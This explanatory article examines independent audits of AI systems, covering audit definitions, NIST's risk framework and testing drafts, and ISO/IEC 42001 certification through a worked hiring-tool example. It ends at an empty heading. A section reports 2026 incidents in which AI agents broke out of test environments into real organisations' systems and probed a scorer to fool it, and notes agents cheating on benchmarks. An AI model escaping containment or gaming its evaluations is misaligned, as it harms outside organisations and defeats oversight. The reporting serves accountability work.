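# Independent audits of AI systems: the standards, their limits, and who is liable when an audit fails

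## What is an AI audit, and what gap in accountability is it meant to close?

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The practice comes from older fields, where accountants audit company books, inspectors audit farms that want an organic label, and makers of medical devices routinely undergo audits. AI developers came to it late, and people in the field still use the word "audit" loosely, for anything from a newspaper investigation to a consultant's report. The definition matters because laws and voluntary commitments of 2026 now call for outside audits of AI developers.

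### The parts of an audit

The usual definition of an audit comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far that evidence meets the audit criteria. An audit therefore has criteria, evidence, a judgement that compares the two, and a report.

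Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applicants, and an employer invites the high scorers to interview. The auditor's criterion might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives this rule as an example of a precise standard, in contrast to the vague ethical principles that some auditors have to work with. The evidence is a record of who applied and who was invited. If 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women were invited, the ratio is 0.7, which is below 0.8. The auditor therefore reports that the tool fails the criterion, and describes the sample and its limits.

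Much of what companies publish about their models lacks one or more of these parts. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The two pass rates above are evaluation results, and the four-fifths rule is the criterion for judging them. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. A red-teamer might discover that hiding the text of the job advertisement in a CV raises its score, but there is still no criterion for how many such tricks are too many. Both kinds of work can supply evidence to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, also treats evaluation as one ingredient of an audit. It adds verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, and reserves "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives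 other people assurance, or grounds for confidence in the conclusion.

An audit may lead to certification, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A certificate may cover less than a buyer would suppose. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment (showing that something meets requirements), certification to a management-system standard applies to the management system, not to the organisation or its products. A vendor with such a certificate has shown that it runs orderly procedures, but its hiring tool may still fail the four-fifths rule.

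An accreditation body checks the certifier, which in turn checks the vendor. Accreditation formally demonstrates that an assessing body is competent for its task, according to ISO wording quoted in Quality Magazine.

### Who does the auditing

Audits are conventionally divided into three types by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the company under examination. In a first-party audit, the company examines its own system, as when a vendor audits a hiring tool it built. In a second-party audit, a customer, such as an employer using the tool, checks that it meets the terms of the contract or hires someone to do so. Ideally, a third-party auditor has neither built nor used the system and has no stake in the result. But *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes, refers to "ostensibly independent parties", and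 in many of those systems the auditee pays the auditor.

Sources label audits inconsistently. CASCO counts an audit by a regulator as second-party, while Raji and colleagues give a US Food and Drug Administration review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit. Birhane and colleagues count anyone under contract to the company as an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. They use "external auditors" for journalists, academics and campaigners, who have no contract and usually little access. A consultancy that the vendor hires is therefore third-party under one definition and internal under another. When a company announces an independent audit, readers learn more from who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could stop publication than from the label.

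### What the auditor examines

An auditor can examine the model, the product in use, or the way a company governs both, and each involves quite different questions. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes this division from earlier work.

To test a model that scores CVs, an auditor might give it pairs of CVs that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's sex or ethnicity, and compare the scores. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces this method to discrimination studies in which researchers sent testers who were alike in all but one respect to the same landlord.

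A product can fail even when the model behind it seemed fine. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If an employer interviews everyone above the men's average, 50% of men and about 42% of women get interviews, a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer raises the cut-off so that only 10% of men pass, about 7% of women pass, and the ratio drops to 0.69, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the vendor has changed nothing. An auditor who examined only the model would not know which cut-off the employer had picked.

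An audit can also examine the company's procedures, including who at the vendor decided that the tool was ready for sale, whether anyone tested it on applicants with disabilities, whether that person could have delayed the release, and where complaints go. Brundage and colleagues think audits of leading developers must cover such procedures because risk arises from the way digital systems, hardware and governance interact, and because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. They call it an abstraction error to judge the whole system from one isolated component.

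### The accountability gap

AI developers write their own safety claims, choose and run the tests, and report the results. The people the systems affect, the customers who buy them and the regulators who oversee them mostly cannot check any of this. In the hiring case, the rejected applicant sees an email, the employer sees scores and the vendor's brochure, and the regulator sees any complaints it receives. Only the vendor can see the training data and the tests that went badly.

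Brundage and colleagues observe that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Even a safety team acting in good faith may narrow its tests or sign off early under pressure to meet a launch date. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details are legitimately secret and most need an expert to interpret them. An auditor is meant to close this gap by examining the confidential material and publishing a conclusion that outsiders can use.

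In this field, the phrase "accountability gap" goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which proposed internal audits as the remedy. Most of its authors worked at Google. Outside investigators had by then exposed serious faults, including facial-analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders tended to arrive after release, when a system had already harmed people, and they could see only its outputs. Employees could examine a system before release and see more than its outputs.

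The process in the 2020 paper has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR for short). The auditors first review the system's intended use and its likely social effects. They then interview the people building it, list the ways it could fail, and gather the documentation on the data and model. Next they test the system, partly with inputs designed to break it. Finally they weigh the results against the company's declared principles and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. Each stage produces documents, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. An audit can also lead the company to stop the project. The paper works through an invented child-abuse screening tool, where a missed case may lead to a child's death and a false alarm may break up a family, and concludes that the company might stall or cancel the project.

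The weakness of an internal audit is that the company's own employees judge its work against its own principles. Raji and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that audits could become reputation management. They meant their process to complement outside scrutiny.

Later events at Google illustrated this limit. Two of the co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, were no longer at the company within about fourteen months of the paper's publication (Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation). *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper with Raji as lead author, argues for outside auditors. It cites Google's dismissal of researchers critical of large language models, as well as reports that Facebook had suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Raji and colleagues also cite conflicting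 accounts of an audit that HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA, as evidence that a company can distort a consultant's work when it controls publication.

Some developers have moved the same way. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on audit standards, cites two statements from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2024 the company called third-party testing a promising idea that needed prototyping. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing and auditing, modeled on aviation regulation, with the power to block a release. Trade associations opposing a related bill called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures or rules of professional conduct. Their objection is more about readiness than principle,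 and the state and federal measures of 2026 have made it urgent.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the event, but only the days from July 7 to July 13.

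Even in that window, the outsiders found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, not the one or two that earlier accounts had assumed (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). They also found that the agents, which could already produce answers to the benchmark, broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had said the agents were stealing the answers. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents, Forlini notes.

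After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. The public might never have learned of the incidents if Anthropic had not disclosed them. Anthropic initially considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Its reason was that the models had been told they had no internet access and had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

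On September 9 Anthropic revised that reading. Closer analysis showed that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Staff also found a fourth incident, missed in the first search, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic added that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but for six weeks the main account of the incidents came from the party with the most at stake, and it was too favourable.

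On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model during the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an inquiry into the company's four cases.

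Outside reviewers can work under much tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But when a company can veto reviews, readers see only the ones it allows to be published.

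### Information and the power to act

Even if the auditor of the hiring tool has full access, does good work and finds that the tool fails, no consequence follows automatically, and the vendor can ignore the report.

Kun argues that accountability requires a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a body of customers, with the power to demand information from whoever is responsible, discuss it with them, and impose a sanction. His model is Magna Carta, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and all twenty-five could enforce redress by arms. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," he writes. An audit helps the forum get information and may inform the discussion, but a sanction requires an employer willing to cancel the contract, a regulator willing to order changes, or a court willing to award damages (who would owe them is a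 separate legal question). Diakopoulos likewise says of auditing in general that auditors produce information, which others have to understand and use.

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to results such as a product recall, a redesign or a change of policy. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' booking software found that it listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to give its flights this preference. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it took regulation to address the bias.

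A favourable audit result can also do harm if a company uses it to deflect questions the auditor never examined. Raji and colleagues report that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal actions over how it had collected the faces. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than the people their products affect.

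## What do NIST's frameworks give an auditor, and what do they leave out?

Vague criteria make it easier for a company to misuse an audit, because an auditor can find that almost any product meets them. An auditor looking for AI criteria in the United States can start with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical guidance. Its central AI document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publishing it. The framework is voluntary and meant for any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI.

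NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that want to manage their own risks. It therefore gives an auditor a long list of desirable outcomes but little help in deciding whether a company has achieved them.

### The four functions

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function contains categories, which contain subcategories. Each subcategory describes in a sentence or two an outcome the organisation should reach. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, counts 72 of these outcomes.

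*Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the American privacy group EPIC, describes Govern as covering top-level policy and the organisation's culture. Govern applies at every stage, while the other three functions can apply to one system at a time. Under GOVERN 1.1, an employer using the CV-scoring tool from the previous section would find out which employment laws apply to the tool and record how it complies with them. Under GOVERN 6.2, the employer would have a plan for failures of high-risk systems from outside suppliers.

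Map means establishing the context. MAP 1.1 lists what an organisation should understand and document, including the system's intended purpose, its users, the relevant laws, and its possible effects on people. The employer would write down that it uses the tool to shortlist applicants for customer-service jobs. That record later helps an auditor, who cannot judge whether a tool works without knowing what it is for.

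Under Measure, the organisation chooses methods and metrics for the risks found under Map, starting with the most significant, and then tests the system. The tests cover seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, able to withstand attacks and recover from failures, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias kept under control. The organisations behind it are open about the system and accountable for it, and people can understand how and why it produces its results. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. Under Manage, the organisation acts on what it has learned. The employer might lower the cut-off score, have a recruiter read the rejected CVs, or stop using the tool.

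### What an organisation produces

NIST also publishes a Playbook, which lists suggested actions and documentation for each subcategory of the framework. Its chapter on measurement, *Measure*, suggests that organisations record why they chose their metrics, which metrics they considered and dropped, and which risks they decided not to measure. It also suggests that they document their test sets and tools, and compare the system's performance before and after release. A company that did all this would give an auditor good evidence. But these are only suggestions, and a company can adopt the framework while keeping much thinner records.

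The framework has no pass mark because it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. NIST's reason is that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. A music service could tolerate one wrong recommendation in ten, but a hospital could not use a scan reader that misses one tumour in ten. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game or oversimplify the existing measures.

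The sample size needed also depends on the use. A test on 1,200 CVs will easily reveal a 10% error rate. But if a medical device fails once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,200 uses has an 89% chance of showing no failures. The Playbook advises making test data representative of the relevant population but gives no figure for how much data that takes. The framework also doesn't require a report, public or private, because NIST meant it as a voluntary aid to management.

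MEASURE 1.3 is the subcategory closest to an audit. It provides for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore meet it using only its own staff. The company also consults outside experts, users and affected communities only as its own risk tolerance requires. The Playbook adds that the company should check whether its testers have enough independence and resources. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, took a firmer position. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* concedes that internal evaluations were the more mature practice, but concludes that they are unlikely to be sufficient, because a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be.

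The 2023 edition is still current. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress, and NIST (2026) listed the revision as future work in a presentation of March 27, but the agency had not released a new text by early December 2026. It plans to update the Playbook only after the framework itself. It is unclear how much the changes will affect the outcomes on bias, so an audit report that cites the AI RMF should give the version number.

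### Turning an outcome into a criterion

MEASURE 2.5 requires an organisation to show that a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, and to document how far that finding holds outside the conditions in which the system was developed. Under the ISO definitions NIST uses, a valid system meets the requirements of its intended use, and a reliable one performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. An auditor could not fail a company on that wording alone, for example when assessing the employer's CV-scoring tool.

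The employer wants to interview qualified people without reading every CV, so the error that matters most is rejecting a qualified applicant. The auditor therefore measures validity by the share of qualified applicants the tool screens out. A more ambitious metric would be how well the scores predict job performance, but the employer has performance records only for people it hired.

The auditor sets the threshold at 10% because the employer's recruiters missed about that share of qualified people when they read CVs by hand in an earlier trial. NIST recommends a human baseline of this kind for systems that replace human work, but warns that baselines are hard to set because AI systems do tasks differently from people. To test reliability, the auditor resubmits each CV in another file format and checks that no more than 2% of decisions change.

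The auditor then draws 1,200 applications at random from the past six months. Two recruiters judge each applicant without seeing the tool's score, and a third settles disagreements. The evidence is the full list of applications, the sampling method, the recruiters' judgements, the tool's score logs, its version number and the cut-off in force. The tool fails if it exceeds either limit. If records are missing for more than 5% of the sample, the auditor reports that no conclusion is possible.

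The recruiters find 400 of the 1,200 applicants qualified. The tool rejected 34 (8.5%) of those 400, and 12 (1%) of the 1,200 decisions changed with the file format. The tool passes. The report should state that the result covers customer-service jobs at this employer, with this version and this cut-off. It does not apply to engineering jobs or to the version the vendor ships next month.

A second auditor could fail the tool on the same data. The measured miss rate is 8.5%, but with 400 qualified applicants the usual 95% margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be 11%. If the whole range must lie below 10%, the employer has not shown that the tool is valid. To meet that rule with the same measured rate, it would need about 1,330 qualified applicants, and so about 4,000 applications. The requirement to demonstrate validity arguably favours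 this stricter reading, but NIST does not settle the matter.

A third auditor might count every disagreement between the tool and the recruiters, reasoning that interviewing unqualified people also costs money. If the tool correctly rejected 600 of the 800 unqualified applicants, it agreed with the recruiters on 966 of 1,200, or 80.5%. The tool would then pass with a threshold of 80% and fail with one of 85%.

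| Choice | NIST's guidance | First auditor's decision | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Pick metrics that show fitness for purpose, and record the ones considered but unused | Share of qualified applicants rejected | Agreement with recruiters on all applicants |
| Threshold | Define acceptable limits | 10% | 5%, or the best rate among rival tools |
| Sample | Represent the relevant population | 1,200 random applications from six months | A full year, with extra applications from small groups |
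| Evidence | Document test sets, metrics and tools | Score logs, recruiters' judgements, version number and cut-off | The same, plus the vendor's own test records |
| Rule for failure | Suggest corrections when performance goes beyond the limits | Measured rate above the limit | Any part of the margin of error above the limit |

In the Playbook, NIST advises the organisation that runs the system to "define acceptable limits". If the employer sets its limit at 25%, the tool passes comfortably, and an auditor who accepts that limit has checked only that the employer kept to its own rule. As a partial safeguard, NIST says organisations should follow any risk criteria already set by law, their sector or their profession, and define a "reasonable" tolerance only where none exist. A hiring audit could use the four-fifths rule on this basis. There may be no such outside figure for a CV scorer's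 miss rate, in which case the auditor has to argue for one.

### Guidance on generative AI and benchmarks

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies or sectors through documents called profiles. The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published in 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It keeps the framework's numbering and adds suggested actions under each subcategory. Under MEASURE 2.3, according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Measure 2*, developers should check claims about a model's capabilities with "empirically validated methods" and share the results of pre-release tests. If the vendor rebuilt its tool on a language model that summarises each CV, an auditor could use this action to ask how the vendor knows the summaries are accurate. The auditor would still have to decide which methods count as validated and how many wrong summaries are too many.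 NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure, and its regularly updated AI landing page, *Super intelligence* (2017), lists a concept note for it.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates advanced models and gives other evaluators more detailed advice on testing. NIST's March presentation describes tests of American and foreign models for general ability, for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemical and biological work, and for resistance to attackers who try to hijack AI agents. It does not list certifying products or accrediting auditors among the centre's activities. CAISI influences audits through methods that others may adopt and through findings about where those methods fail. For example, it has found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt, and that AI agents try to cheat on standard tests to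 score higher.

CAISI's main guidance for evaluators is AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks. These are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that needs no human grader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and lists third-party evaluators among the intended readers. The draft covers, in order, setting objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until March 31. It describes the practices as preliminary and says automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of an evaluation.

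The reporting stage matters to an auditor because one set of answers can support two different claims. ExecutiveGov reports that a related publication, AI 800-3, separates two measures of performance that may differ and need different calculations: the score on the benchmark itself and an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. A model that gets 160 of 200 questions right has scored exactly 80% on that benchmark. As an estimate for all questions of the same type, 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. If one evaluator reports the benchmark score and another reports the wider estimate, a reader may think that they disagree.

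CAISI has continued to add drafts. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST opened one for comment on November 24, with comments due by February 22. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for instance in planning a cyberattack. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the heading under which NIST now files its AI work, and it now calls the centre CAISSI in its notices.

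### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST groups the ways of checking an AI system under the name TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes the four. Evaluation is the broad term, for judging by a documented method whether something meets defined criteria. NIST uses the word more widely than usual, so an audit is one form of evaluation. Testing measures a defined characteristic by a repeatable procedure. Verification compares a product with its specification, and validation compares it with the needs of its intended use. For example, the vendor might verify that its tool reads every file format named in the contract, and the employer might validate that the tool finds good customer-service staff.

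NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft, AI 200-2, on how an organisation can design its own assessment. The draft was open for comment from August 7 to October 6, 2026. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. The organisation starts from what it wants to know, builds an assessment to find out, runs it, and examines what the results support.

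The finished assessment is called the "TEVV-Athlon", after sporting contests with several events. Its events and tools produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the hiring tool, the concept might be usefulness to recruiters. One event could be rescoring the 1,200 past applications, and another could be a month in which recruiters use the tool at work. The assessment's tools might include score logs and a questionnaire, which would supply data for one block on missed applicants and another on time saved.

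The several events are meant to guard against a known weakness of single scores. In its draft, NIST cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A vendor that knows its tool will face the file-format test can fix the fault that test checks for and leave similar ones alone. NIST therefore recommends combining several approaches, including tests under real conditions. The most useful product of the method for an auditor may be the record from the first two stages, which shows what the company wanted to learn and why it chose its measurements. Without that record, an auditor cannot easily tell whether the company left out an awkward test by accident or on purpose.

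### How a zero draft becomes a standard

Everything described so far is guidance that NIST issues under its own name. A consensus standard comes from a standards body, whose members must agree on the text, and that can take years. NIST started its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed this up and bring in people who seldom take part. NIST selects a topic after public consultation, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it in response to comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal.

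The draft on TEVV goes next to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft, and SC 42 would have to take it up. From then on, NIST would have no more say than any other contributor, and the text could change a good deal.

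The documentation draft is further along. NIST released a full text in July 2026 and took comments until September 16. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes templates that would let companies document their datasets and models in a consistent and comparable way. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. If vendors adopted such templates, an auditor could immediately see which fields a vendor had left blank and compare two vendors' records line by line. But the templates are for public documents, and an auditor will usually also need confidential ones.

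So far, NIST has published only the 2025 outline of its proposed TEVV standard. The standard would define terms, describe how to turn an organisation's objectives into a testing plan, and explain what to report. It would not prescribe particular methods, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast. The outline also describes limits that no standard can remove (a later section covers the statistical ones). Formal verification of large models is generally out of reach, results go out of date, and some objectives are hard to define as precisely as a high-assurance audit would require.

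One of its examples shows how an early choice can undermine an audit. If an organisation defines "system security" as the security of the model alone, the tests won't cover the surrounding infrastructure, and a good result will be little evidence that the system is secure. The security-test incidents of 2026 involved this kind of infrastructure, since they began in test environments that failed to contain the models.

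### Flexibility and comparable results

Some evaluators support NIST's preference for flexible guidance. Hugging Face (2025) praised the agency for avoiding prescriptive methods in the TEVV outline, but objected to treating TEVV as the only approach to evaluation, because benchmarking, safety testing and other approaches serve different purposes. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, argues that companies easily become good at proving they completed an assessment, whether or not it examined the right risk. He thinks auditors and regulators are reasonable to press for consistency, but that this pressure could turn the TEVV-Athlon into the kind of checklist it was meant to replace.

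Flaws in current benchmarks support this view. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that such flaws are frequent in widely used tests of AI agents. Some scoring programs are brittle or incomplete, and agents can exploit some of the software that runs the tests. Some test data has leaked into training data, and some results lack any statistical test. If NIST had written a required benchmark into the AI RMF in 2023, companies might now be passing a test that measured very little.

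However, this flexibility creates problems for everyone outside the company. In the hiring example, three auditors examined the same 1,200 applications and reached different verdicts, and each could truthfully cite MEASURE 2.5. An employer comparing two vendors could not tell whether the better report came from a better tool or a more lenient auditor. A vendor could also approach several auditors and hire the one with the most convenient threshold. The problem grows where a law rewards companies for following the framework, because a court or regulator then has to decide what counts as following it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) observes that assessments against a defined standard are well suited to prompting action, such as a required repair or a decision on market access. A regulator has much less basis for acting on an assessment whose terms the company chose.

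Marks is mainly concerned with a company that wants to understand its own system, and for that purpose a tailored evaluation is probably better than a uniform one. An audit, however, has to persuade people who took no part in designing it. They do not need the same metric for every product, but they do need to know who chose the metric, threshold, sample and rule for failure, and whether that happened before anyone saw the results. An auditor could publish those choices in advance, as medical researchers register their trials, and lose little flexibility. NIST's outline already calls for reports to explain why evaluators made their choices and what they could not measure, but it does not require evaluators to commit to a threshold beforehand.

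Comparable results also need shared tests, at least for products with the same use. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Every model will answer the same questions, and developers will find it harder to inflate scores if they cannot train on the data. The same month, an international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the United States, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice (AISI, 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

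In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it had not released the text. Auditors cannot use the framework's criteria without that text. An auditor who needs a pass mark today has to take it from a law, a contract or a certifiable standard. NIST has published a table matching the AI RMF's outcomes to one such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that has organised its records around the AI RMF can reuse many of them when it seeks certification.

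## Which standards can an AI company or product be certified against?

A company that wants an outside certificate for its AI work will usually look first at ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, wrote the standard, and the two organisations published it in December 2023. Unlike the NIST framework, it consists of requirements that a company can fail to meet. They apply to the company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to set and pursue goals for its AI work. American accountants and a start-up offer reports and certificates with a different focus. From December 2027, European law will require some AI products to go through a formal assessment before sale.

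### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, in the same order as in ISO's older standards for quality management and information security. Under clauses 4 and 5, the company decides which activities the management system will cover, and its top managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6, on planning, the company assesses the risks of its AI work, decides what to do about them, and sets up a process for assessing how its systems could affect individuals and society. The remaining clauses require it to train staff and keep documents, carry out its plans, measure the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

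An annex lists 38 more specific safeguards, called controls. They cover matters such as data quality, technical documentation, dealings with suppliers, and a channel for staff to report concerns. A company may leave out a control, but it must record the omission and its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company also sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. The vendor of the CV-scoring tool must decide how to measure the tool's performance and which risks to tolerate, but the standard gives no figure for how many qualified applicants the tool may reject. On that point, it gives an auditor no more help than the AI RMF does. Its main addition is mandatory duties, such as internal audits and corrective action.

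### How a certification audit runs

Certification bodies, most of them private firms, certify organizations for a fee, following the general rules in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO itself does not certify anyone.

In stage 1, the auditors read the vendor's documents, including its policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and latest internal audit. They judge whether the vendor is ready and plan the rest of the work. In stage 2, they check whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They interview developers and managers and follow a sample of cases through the records. If the vendor's procedure requires a bias test before each release, the auditors pick several releases and ask to see the tests.

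Each failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, for instance if the vendor has never done an internal audit. The vendor must correct a major nonconformity, and the auditors must verify the correction, before the certification body can issue a certificate. For a minor one, such as a single missing signature, a credible plan to correct it is enough. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

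The certificate lasts three years, and auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a year. These visits are shorter than the original audit and concentrate on changes, complaints, internal audits and earlier nonconformities. Before the certificate expires, the auditors examine the whole system again and the certification body decides whether to renew it. The certification body can also suspend or withdraw the certificate during the three years.

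ISO/IEC 42006 supplements these general rules with requirements for certifiers that handle AI. ISO (2025) presents it as a way to ensure they have the competence and rigour to assess organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems. The additions mostly concern certifiers' staff. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that staff need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. An auditor with a background in information security may be expert at reading a risk register but not know whether a set of test CVs is representative. IEC (2025) classes the work as third-party conformity assessment, but the certificate still covers only the management system.

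The earliest accredited certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 qualified before ISO published its final rules on certifiers' AI competence, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, the ANSI National Accreditation Board granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba in May 2025.

ISO and its national members make money by selling the standards (ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006), and certification bodies make money by selling audits. BSI does both, since it is Britain's national standards body and another part of the group certifies companies. The experts who draft the standards usually come from national committees, and many work for technology or consulting firms that will later have to meet the requirements or advise on them.

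### A valid certificate and a bad model

Suppose the vendor has twelve models, each for a different type of job. Its written procedure requires it to test every model twice a year. If a model rejects more than 10% of qualified applicants, the head of product must either withdraw it or accept the risk in writing, with reasons and a review date. In March, the test shows that the model for engineering jobs rejects 30% of qualified applicants. The head of product accepts the risk because a new version is due the following spring.

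An auditor who opens this file in June finds a test plan, a result, a signature from the right person and a review date that has not passed. Because the vendor followed its procedure, the auditor has no nonconformity to record, and the certificate stays valid even though the tool rejects 300 of every 1,000 qualified engineers who apply.

The auditor may never examine the engineering model's records. If auditors check the records of three models at each visit and never repeat one, they will have seen nine of the twelve models by the end of the second surveillance visit, which leaves a one-in-four chance that they missed the engineering model. The vendor could also have left it out from the start, because a certificate applies only to the activities named in its scope. A buyer should therefore read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

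The auditor would have a clear nonconformity if nobody had tested the model or if the review date had passed without action. The vendor would also find it harder to sign off on an unlawful result, because the standard requires its AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But a certification auditor does not rule on whether a product is legal, and a high miss rate is often lawful.

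There is a reasonable case for certifying procedures anyway. A test result goes out of date with the next version of the model, but a company that reliably tests its models and follows up on the results is more likely to catch later faults, including ones no outside tester would have thought of. The same auditors can also apply the same requirements to a hospital, a bank and a chatbot company. But for an employer deciding whether to buy the tool today, the certificate is weak evidence of how the tool performs. The employer would learn more from the March test result, which the certificate does not include.

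### The accountants' reports

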